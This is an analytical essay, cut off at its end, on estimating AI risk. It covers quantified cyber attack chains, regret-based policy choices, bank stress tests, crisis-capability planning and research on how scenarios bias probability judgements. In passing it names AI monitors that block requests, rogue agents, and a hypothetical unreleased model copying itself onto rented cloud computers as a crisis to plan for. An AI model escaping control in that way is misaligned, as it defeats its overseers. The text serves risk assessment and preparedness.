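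The probability of success is itself the product of a chain of steps. The team first used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, and an expert reviewed each model. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, these second estimates came from nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team had approached. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their differences, and then estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for this scenario alone, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional personas and had one human expert check the results for implausible values.

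In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in autumn 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two they reduced it, partly because the simulated experts thought AI would get in the attackers' way. But the team also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. The team calculated the average for quantities such as damage as

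average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example where the lowest, most likely and highest values are 1, 2 and 30, the weighted average is 6.5. If the highest value is 6 instead, the average falls to 2.5. Some of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore come from how the simulated experts handled uncertainty.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these estimates together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The human estimates also had such a long tail that the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers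 for decisions but think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities.

### Numbers without a failure history

Nuclear engineers can often get failure rates for well-understood parts such as pumps and valves, but AI developers have much less data to work from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well safeguards work as severely limited, so even the 0.1 and 0.2 in the worked example would be hard to establish for a real system.

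Analysts ask experts to estimate the likelihood of steps in such a chain. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed specialists increasingly difficult cybersecurity tasks and asked how likely attackers would be to complete one step of an attack if they had an AI able to solve those tasks. Their answers suggested that the models of the time might raise the likelihood of success by 5–10%. This figure is a careful summary of opinion, as no experiment had measured the effect.

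Historical figures can be nearly as uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. The two figures measure different things, and the paper treats the FBI's as a lower bound, but an analyst who started from it would get a far smaller total. Anterola and colleagues also chose their own values for success probabilities and several other inputs, which they label illustrative. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number.

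The absence of past attacks is some evidence of how likely they were. If a type of attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 years, so 30 years without one makes a rate that high unlikely. However, this is evidence only about those 30 years, and the analyst wants to know whether AI has changed the rate since.

### Chains that nobody listed

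The total risk is the sum of the risks from every chain, so leaving one out makes the estimate too low. Suppose three listed chains together have a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a fourth that nobody thought of adds another 3%. Even if analysts estimate the first three correctly, they will report a risk of 2% when the true risk is 5%.

Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and removed those they considered unrealistic. This is sensible when experts have limited time, but it is likely to miss some attacks, because those that become possible only with AI won't appear in past records. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't model completely new threats. Even when analysts can imagine such an attack, its starting rate may be zero, and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

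Omitting alternative routes within a chain has a similar effect. The cyber models generally require an attacker to complete every step, but a real attacker who fails at one may find a way around it. Small errors also compound over a long chain. If an analyst underestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 10%, the estimate for the whole chain will be about a third of what it should be. People also make systematic mistakes when judging whole chains of events.

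Murray and colleagues make two simplifications that probably raise their estimate of harm. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI, and they leave out new defences that potential victims might adopt in response. Other simplifications lower the estimate, so their totals are neither a safe minimum nor a safe maximum, and nobody knows whether the errors cancel out.

Jackson and colleagues think the problem is larger than a few missing chains of events. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can largely specify in advance how a system might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in too many settings for that. They also report that there is no agreed state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to use it.

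Koessler and Schuett (2023) warn in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that event trees and fault trees alone may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve interacting technical, economic and political causes. They recommend exploring alternatives such as system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts look for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, even when no part has broken. This may reveal chains of events that a list of failures would miss, but it doesn't give their probabilities.

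### Correcting explicit guesses

Supporters of quantified chains reply that people already make decisions using guesses about these risks, and that written numbers are easier to correct than words such as "significant". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If estimates of actual harm show no rise, the modelers know they need to review the model.

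In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues had separate figures for each factor, so they could see that human and simulated experts largely agreed about the chances of success but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. If one group had only rated the risk "high" and the other "moderate", the researchers would not have known what to investigate next.

Correcting a prediction is much harder when the predicted change is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. A tenfold rise in cybercrime would be hard to miss, but a 20% rise could go undetected when estimates of the cost range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even a clear rise would not show whether AI had caused it. Analysts can often learn more by checking individual steps in the chain, such as how often a monitor blocks requests that the model has already failed to refuse.

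Real events expose a mistake sooner when people make the attempt more often. With 1,000 attempts a year, the two versions of the worked example predict 10 and 40 harmful incidents, so a company that kept good records could tell within a year which was closer. With one attempt a year, they predict an average of one incident every 100 years and one every 25 years. Decades could pass before anyone discovered that the two safeguards shared a weakness, and if the first incident were catastrophic, the discovery would come too late to prevent the harm.

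## Stress tests of policies, banks and services

A ministry or bank often has to choose between plans long before it can know how likely each danger is. A finished set of scenarios can still help it compare what it could lose under each plan.

### Two plans in three scenarios

Suppose a benefits agency must decide how to process claims (the example and its numbers are invented). Option A keeps the present system, which staff run with some help from an AI supplier. Option B is a more expensive system that uses AI to check every claim and can switch to a backup supplier if the main one fails. If AI progresses slowly, the agency gets little for the extra money. If AI progresses fast, criminals send in more false claims than the old system can screen. The table gives each option's loss in millions of pounds, with its regret in brackets:

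| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (0) | 6 (0) | 20 (10) | 10 | 5.0 |
| B | 6 (4) | 7 (1) | 10 (0) | 4 | 6.7 |

*Regret* is the loss beyond that of the best option in the same scenario:

regret of option *a* in scenario *s* = loss of *a* in *s* − smallest loss of any option in *s*

An agency that wants to minimize its largest regret picks B, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 10 for A. This method doesn't require probabilities, so it suits people who can't agree on them. An agency that assigns the scenarios probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and wants to minimize expected loss picks A, whose expected loss is 5.0, compared with 6.7 for B.

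Analysts can also use the table to find out how precise the probabilities need to be. If slow progress stays twice as likely as continued progress, B has the lower expected loss once the probability of fast progress passes 3/13, or about 23%. Two officials who disagree about that probability need to resolve their disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of this threshold, such as 10% and 40%. If their estimates were 5% and 15%, both would choose A.

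The result also depends on which options the analysts list. Suppose they add option C, which gains 8 with slow progress but loses 7 with continued progress and 100 with fast progress. C is a bad choice by either rule, with a largest regret of 90 and an expected loss of 7.3. But its gain with slow progress raises the regret of the other two options in that scenario, to 10 for A and 14 for B. A's largest regret is now the smallest of the three, even though the gains and losses for A and B haven't changed.

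Leaving out a good option matters more. The agency could start with A and switch to B at the first clear sign of fast progress. If switching late raises the loss with fast progress from 10 to 13, this plan loses 2, 6 and 13. Its largest regret is 3 and its expected loss is 4.3, so it beats both A and B under either rule. GO-Science notes that the real future could move from one of its scenarios into another, which is a good reason to consider plans that can change. But the agency would have to notice the change in time. In the OECD's set, the three scenarios in which progress doesn't stall differed by less than METR's measurement error throughout the first year.

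### When the backup supplier is unavailable

All the losses in the table assume that backup suppliers stay available. Suppose they don't, and that with fast progress A then loses 22 and B loses 25. A is now better in every scenario, so neither the regret rule nor any set of probabilities favours B. The agency would not have discovered this by debating the odds of fast progress, because the table had no column for supplier failure.

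Such an assumption has already proved wrong for European users of AI. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports a speech by Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), about an American export-control directive of June 2026. The directive covered two advanced models, and their provider responded by suspending access, which abruptly cut Europe off. The provider restored the general-use model weeks later, but only organisations vetted by the American government could use the other. A second American supplier would be a poor backup against such an order, because the same government could restrict it too.

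Analysts should, however, vary a fixed assumption that might fail rather than replace it with its opposite, which can mislead them just as much. If the agency keeps the original three scenarios and adds a fourth, fast progress without backup suppliers, B's regret in that scenario is 3. B's largest regret is still 4 and A's is still 10, so B is again the choice under the regret rule.

### The health department's three scenarios

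Britain's health department used the national scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, kept three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and asked the same questions about each.

Once it had ruled out weak AI, the department could concentrate on what else might go wrong, such as poor security or a lack of international cooperation. Suppose a plan for AI in hospitals works in Augmented Growth but fails in Transformation Economy, where AI is equally capable. The planners can rule out inadequate AI and examine the reliance on two American suppliers, or the effects of people no longer supervising most tasks. Using the same questions for each scenario also lets them compare the answers line by line. A list of questions written in advance may still miss a problem that arises in only one scenario.

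The choice removed both scenarios in which progress slows. Deleting the equivalent column, the first, from the benefits agency's table would reduce B's largest regret from 4 to 1 and make B look almost free of risk. The weighted result would also change. If the agency rescaled the two remaining probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, the expected loss would be 9.5 for A and 7.75 for B, so B would be the better choice under both rules. A department that drops the slow scenarios in effect gives them a probability of zero, and is then likely to underestimate what it could lose by spending heavily on AI that disappoints.

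It also leaves out Open Frontier, a scenario in which hospitals would be exposed to AI-enabled crime even though AI progress had slowed. GO-Science warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks and other risks could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

Assuming that AI will be highly capable is reasonable when the aim is to prepare for disruption, because officials have limited time and the biggest disruptions occur in high-capability scenarios. The same assumption is a poor basis for deciding how much to invest in AI, because that decision depends on whether the technology will work well enough to repay the money.

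### Planning for responses instead of worlds

GO-Science's scenarios describe a whole country in 2030, leaving departments to work out what they would need in an emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues object in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that scenarios of this kind explore possible worlds without focusing on what a government must be able to do. In Slow Burn, for example, security measures contain most harms, but the summary doesn't specify who would order a cloud company to shut down a server, or under what law.

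They find the opposite fault in Britain's register of national risks. The assessment behind it requires a likelihood for every risk, and it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Likelihood rankings have also misled planners before. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, which happened with COVID-19.

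Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from specific crises and listing the government capabilities that each would require. For example, officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers that agency would need. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

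The team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, it looked for scenarios at every combination of three yes-or-no factors. For cyberattacks, the factors are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether a human approves the decisive action. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, and the finished library has 28 scenarios. The method is meant to make any bias in the choice of scenarios visible. American emergency planners once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorist attacks.

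A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, the raters first answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability meet a need that arises in the scenario?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under Mengesha and colleagues' "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is relevant and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. Unlike regret in the benefits agency's table, this rule involves no comparison with the best alternative. Under a stricter "decisive-only" rule, the capability must score 3 for effectiveness.

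The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two raters assessed each. Organising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this held in a full study, a government could start preparing before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But four of their five rules use the same threshold for effectiveness, which explains some of the agreement. Under the decisive-only rule, which has a higher threshold, organising institutions qualified in about one of the 28 scenarios (4%). Containing an AI system's deployment qualified in about nine (32%), the highest share of any capability.

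A ranking of capabilities may also be the wrong guide to spending. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If the response fails when any one of them is missing, a government that pays for only the top three would get almost no protection against those crises. It would do better to acquire everything needed for one type of crisis at a time, starting with the types that need the fewest capabilities. In the pilot, biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities, and existing institutions could handle more of the work.

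The library leans towards severe events because the team kept the more serious scenario whenever several fitted the same combination. The team also compared the library with GO-Science's five worlds and found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them, but most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, without probabilities, the mix of scenarios implicitly gives some kinds of crisis more weight than others, and that the method covers what a government should have but not when to pay for it.

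Mengesha and colleagues' criticism of world-scale scenarios is fair for emergency planning, but a list of crisis capabilities would not help a labour ministry decide how many retraining places to fund. Mass unemployment can build up over years without any single event for an emergency team to contain. They also acknowledge that exploring possible worlds may be a necessary step before studying particular failures.

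### Fixing the shock or fixing the loss

Bank supervisors have a firmer starting point than ministries do. Banks report their loans, investments and capital, and a loss of €1 million reduces a bank's capital by €1 million before tax. Supervisors can therefore say exactly what they hold fixed, even when the shock itself is a guess. These are the main European and British exercises that bear on AI or could be adapted to it:

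| Exercise | What the organisers fix | What they want to find out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide bank stress test | Balance sheets of 31 December 2026, with a baseline and an adverse scenario for 2027–2029 | How much capital each bank would have left | Due to start in late January 2027 |
| ECB reverse stress test | A capital loss of at least 300 basis points | Which geopolitical events could cause it, and how each bank would limit the damage | Finished |
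| Bank of England private-markets exercise | A supply and geopolitical shock, a deep recession and a fall in AI valuations | What happens to the flow of credit | Under way, due to finish in 2027 |
| Bank of England operational resilience test | A scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models | How firms respond and restore services | Planned for 2027 |
| British authorities' coordination exercise | Several frontier-AI incidents at once | How the authorities work together | Scheduled for December 2026 |

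Results of the EU-wide test are expected in late July 2027, according to newmoney's *Stress tests 2027*. Ta Nea's *«Πόρτα» από τον SSM στην επιστροφή δανείων στις τράπεζες* (2026) expects the European Banking Authority, which runs the test, to pay special attention to a stock-market crisis with a large fall in the shares of big AI companies, though this is a newspaper's expectation and not a published scenario.

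The date of the balance sheets could affect the result. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that share prices had already fallen sharply by late November on doubts about AI companies' prospects, although the Bank of England still considered prices stretched. Losses that banks take before 31 December will be part of their starting position, but the test will reflect later losses only if they resemble the adverse scenario.

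In a reverse stress test, the supervisor specifies a loss and asks banks what could cause it. WAM's *European Central Bank urges EU banks to brace for geopolitical challenges* (2026) reports that the ECB asked banks to identify geopolitical events that would reduce their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. Large euro-area banks averaged about 16%, so a typical bank had to identify events that would lower its ratio to 13% or less. Banks also had to explain how they would reduce the loss.

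The exercise covered 110 banks. *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026), from Luxembourg's banking association ABBL, reports that the banks could generally write meaningful scenarios reflecting their own weaknesses. An outsider writing a single scenario for all of them would probably have missed many of those weaknesses. But because each bank tests a different scenario, the supervisor can't rank them by how well they would withstand the same event. A bank also has some incentive to choose an event so extreme that nobody would expect it to prepare.

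A supervisor could apply the design of the ECB's geopolitical stress test to AI. A bank that has lent heavily to data-centre builders might name a collapse in AI investment, while one that lends mostly to office workers might name rapid automation. Because these banks are exposed to opposite outcomes, a common scenario with a crash in AI shares would test the first much harder than the second.

As announced, the British and European exercises similarly omit a world like Transformation Economy, where AI works well, firms use it widely, and borrowers can't repay their loans because they have lost their jobs. In the Bank of England's private-markets exercise, AI disappoints investors, with valuations falling and the technology's development held back. In the Bank's planned operational test, the danger comes from very capable AI.

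### Shocks that come from the response

The private-markets exercise is the Bank of England's second to examine the financial system as a whole instead of testing firms individually. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), officials were discussing AI in October as one possible subject for the next system-wide exercise. The article relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision.

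A system-wide design matters for AI because some of the feared losses would come from how firms react. In a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. CNA reports that she described scenario analysis and simulations focused on herding, in which AI agents make similar trades at the same time and deepen a fall in prices.

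An ordinary stress test would struggle to detect herding. If the supervisor specifies a 20% fall in share prices, each bank calculates its loss from that fall, whether or not AI agents would have deepened it to 40%. Supervisors often also assume that a bank keeps the same size and mix of assets during the test, which makes banks comparable but rules out the selling that spreads the damage. To study herding, analysts have to start with a smaller shock, let the simulated traders respond, and measure how far prices fall.

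They would then need to know how the agents behave, and there is little experience to draw on. In the survey that Lagarde cited, only 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April that firms had yet to use advanced AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole system, although it warned that this could change quickly. A simulation with more agents than firms now use can still help supervisors decide what to monitor, but its numerical results are hypothetical because they depend on assumptions about those agents.

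### A solvent bank that cannot operate

Capital does not protect banks from every kind of failure. *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's executive board, gives the example of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. In 2023, a ransomware attack on its New York branch disrupted the settlement of trades in American government bonds. The bank had plenty of money, so supervisors looking only at its capital would have had no reason to worry, but it reportedly had to send a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

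In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee found that growing frontier-AI capabilities were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to more sophisticated agents and open-weight models, and to recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control, individually and in groups. It also warned that shared technologies and providers were making financial firms more interconnected.

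According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience test. The test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services such as payments and access to accounts. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years.

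In a test like this, the assumption about backup suppliers may matter more than the attack. If every bank plans to move its payments to the same second cloud company, a plan that works for one bank can fail when all of them use it at once, because the company may not have enough room. Organisers would miss this if they tested banks one at a time and assumed that the company always had room.

The ECB instead ordered banks to submit plans by 31 October for defending themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*. Supervisors will still need to find out whether a bank's staff could carry out its plan in time.

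Not every shock will resemble one that somebody planned for. In *EZB/Elderson*, Bentzien reports an October 2026 speech in which Elderson argued that scenarios and risk models are only part of the answer to "unknown unknowns". He was speaking mainly about climate and nature, but he listed AI among the other risks banks face. He wanted banks to hold spare capital, cash and operating capacity, and to use scenarios to check whether they could make decisions quickly when conditions changed. Spare capacity costs money in every scenario, even when nothing happens, so it tends to score poorly in a table that covers only the shocks people have thought of.

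### Acting out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, participants play through a crisis, usually in their own jobs, while organisers tell them what has happened and reveal more as they respond. British financial authorities scheduled a similar exercise for December 2026 to examine how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI occurred at the same time. Business Quarter described the exercise in late November, before there were any findings to report. In October, an industry group had simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, a topical subject after recent outages at Microsoft and Google.

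Role-play can expose conflicts between plans that look sound separately. In an invented example, AI agents attack two banks. The financial regulator's written plan is to keep payments running and wait for technical advice from the cybersecurity agency. The agency's plan is to advise disconnecting the affected systems once the regulator has confirmed that customers can manage without them. In the role-play, each team waits for the other, and the payments system stays connected while the attack spreads.

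Time pressure is also easier to reproduce in a tabletop exercise than in a written questionnaire. The European Systemic Risk Board has warned that as AI advances, the time between a first cyber exploit and widespread automated exploitation could fall from weeks to hours. A bank can take days to write a good answer to a supervisor's questionnaire, but in a timed exercise its staff may discover that the only person allowed to disconnect a supplier can't be reached.

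Participants also get to know the people they would have to call in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that officials built their networks for responding to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 only once those crises had begun. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, which costs little. An exercise is an inexpensive way to check whether everyone agrees on which institution leads.

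An exercise provides weaker evidence about how a real crisis would unfold. The organisers decide whether a player's countermeasure works, and if they overestimate how well a monitor stops rogue agents, the players will learn to rely on it. A single run also shows only what one group did, and a different regulator or a more cautious bank executive might have changed the outcome. Organisers can partly address this by running the same opening scenario with several groups and changing one condition at a time, such as whether the backup supplier can be reached.

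## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

Psychologists study how scenarios change judgement by giving one group a scenario, giving another group a different version or none, and comparing the groups' judgements. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations left probabilities out of their scenario sets, but readers still form opinions about what is likely. A minister who finds a scenario convincing may plan for it, even though the details that make it convincing also make it less likely.

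### What each detail costs

Every detail in a scenario is one more thing that has to come true. Take five from a story like Transformation Economy: AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks, firms hand whole projects to it, two companies supply the leading systems, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Suppose each is 80% likely once the ones before it have happened (an invented figure). The chance that all five happen is

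0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. A sixth detail would reduce it to 26%.

The general principle is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every future in which A and B both happen is also one in which B happens, so A and B together can't be more likely than B alone.

A planner rarely needs every detail of the story to come true, though. Mass unemployment would overwhelm a retraining scheme whether two companies or ten supplied the AI. The probability of something close enough to matter is therefore higher than the 33% for this exact story. If the five details are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least four of them hold.

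### The conjunction fallacy

People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda to 142 students as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

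Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with short scenarios about the following year. In 1982 they questioned 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some people judged the probability of an event alone, and others judged the same event together with a possible cause. These are the geometric means of their answers:

| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
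|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| A complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| A 30% drop in American oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

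Forecasters who read about an invasion gave a diplomatic break more than three times the probability that other forecasters did, even though many of them had used scenarios in their own work. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Someone who reads a single published scenario also sees only one version and has nothing to alert them to the mistake.

Much of the error seems to come from the causal link between the parts. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with a different man, Mr G., being over 55, the error rate fell to 29%. This is awkward for scenario writers, because good practice requires them to explain how one development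 leads to another. Checking a scenario for consistency therefore tends to make it more believable, even if the check doesn't make it more likely.

Some psychologists object that "probable" has several everyday meanings, so people may have answered a different question. Tversky and Kahneman had tested some versions of this objection. When they asked another group which statement about Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Doctors made the same error in 91% of comparisons between a single symptom and a pair that included it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 doctors how they had interpreted the question, 60 had correctly understood that the patient could have other symptoms too. The wording may explain some of the errors, but probably not all. The researchers also designed their questions to produce mistakes, so the 85% figure is weak evidence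 of how common the fallacy is in ordinary planning.

Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people less likely to rate a combination of events as more probable than one of the events alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Someone collecting judgements about AI could likewise ask people to consider 100 possible versions of 2030 and estimate how many have unemployment above 10%, and how many have it above 10% because AI has taken over office work.

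Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was possible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge probabilities. This was partly because a plan usually succeeds by a single route, which is easy to describe, but can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. If a safety plan could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a probability of 3%, it would have a 46% chance of failing, which is higher than most readers would expect after reading a convincing story about how the plan works.

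### More ways for something to happen

A scenario set can also change people's judgements by dividing the future into parts. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The theory expresses the judged probability of A, as opposed to B, as

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

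Here s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Unpacking a description into specific possibilities usually brings more evidence to mind.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that an official is estimating the chance that AI will cause a bank to fail by 2030. The support is 2 for "yes" and 8 for "no", so the official says 2/10, or 20%. A colleague then replaces "yes" with three possible causes: a cyberattack, a cloud outage or a crash caused by trading agents. Their total support is 3.5, so the answer rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If the colleague had instead listed several ways banks could avoid failure, and this had raised the support for "no" to 12, the answer would have fallen to 2/14, or about 14%.

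Unpacking can improve a judgement. The change from 20% to 30% shows only that at least one of the answers was wrong. The official may have forgotten about cloud outages at first, in which case 30% could be closer to the truth. Adding a missing event chain can correct a risk estimate in the same way.

Three of the five scenarios in the British set describe routes to fairly capable AI, and two describe slower progress. If support theory applies to these readers, this uneven unpacking should make capable AI seem more likely to them than a set with the opposite balance would. The effect would have been even stronger for the health department, which kept only the three high-capability scenarios.

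When there are more than two possible outcomes, the theory also predicts that separate judgements will add up to more than 100%. For example, each of three outcomes might have a support of 4 when someone considers it alone. When the person judges one outcome, the other two should together have a support of 8, but they may get only 6 if they are lumped together as "anything else". Each outcome then receives 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, and the total is 120%.

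### Tetlock's foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, after scenario exercises, political experts gave probabilities totalling more than 100% to outcomes that could not occur together. As Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the method, the experts saw several alternative scenarios before they began their own analysis, which was supposed to open their minds. Open-minded "foxes" were the most affected. This was an exception to the book's main finding, which Econlib (2006) summarizes as foxes predicting better than theory-driven "hedgehogs".

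A likely reason is that foxes can see some sense in almost any well-told story, while hedgehogs dismiss stories that conflict with their theory. This openness usually helps foxes, but here it would lead them to give each scenario too much credit.

Rescaling the probabilities so they add up to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with 55%, 25%, 10% and 10% for four outcomes, and after reading a scenario about each of the last three, raises those to 40%, 30% and 30%. The total is now 155%, and rescaling gives about 35%, 26%, 19% and 19%. The first outcome's probability has fallen by about 20 percentage points, although the expert may have learned nothing new about the world.

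Such a shift could change a decision. In the benefits agency's table, the more expensive system had the lower expected loss once the probability of fast progress passed about 23%. An official who raised their estimate from 10% to 30% after reading a vivid account of fast progress would switch to the more expensive system.

### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Consultants recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, and some evidence supports this. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with students. In one of these, published in 1993, Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each forecast. After using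 scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work because the conjunction fallacy makes unlikely futures believable, which counteracts people's overconfidence in the future they expect. If he is right, the benefit he found and the harm Tetlock found may have the same cause. Taking other futures more seriously would help a manager who is certain that next year will resemble this one, but it would harm a forecaster whose probabilities were already sensible.

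In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 psychology students read no scenarios, one or two, and then forecast quantities such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario raised their confidence, and reading two conflicting scenarios didn't lower it compared with reading one.

Phadnis and colleagues point out two differences between the studies that might explain the conflict. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not, so something other than the scenarios may have led his students to widen their ranges. Schoemaker's MBA students also probably knew more about their subjects than Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology students knew about murder rates.

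Another possible explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished how confident people felt from how much uncertainty they expressed, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect the uncertainty. After reading two stories, a person might feel better informed and therefore more confident, yet still give a wider range. An organiser who only asks participants how confident they feel could miss the added uncertainty.

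In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) also tested accuracy. They gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students who saw only the charts missed this forecast by 16.9 units on average. Those who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario missed it by 24.3 units on average if the scenarios were mild and 23.4 if extreme.

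The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Nearly all the students, with or without scenarios, underestimated how much demand varied. Goodwin and colleagues think students believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's demand and discounted the other, which made them read too much into random movements. The experiment was an unfavourable test of scenarios, because underlying demand never changed and so the stories contained no useful information. But readers of AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake. A single high time-horizon measurement might convince them that they are living in the Progress Accelerates scenario, even if the result is within METR's margin of error.

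A second scenario can also change how people interpret the first. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw an opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original scenario, and were more confident in them. Each scenario describes a separate possible world, so reading one should not change what someone expects in the other. If the result applies to longer scenarios, officials would predict higher unemployment in Take-Off after reading Slow Burn than after reading Take-Off alone. A team that wants conditional forecasts could avoid the problem by giving each scenario to a different group of people.

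### Effects on decisions

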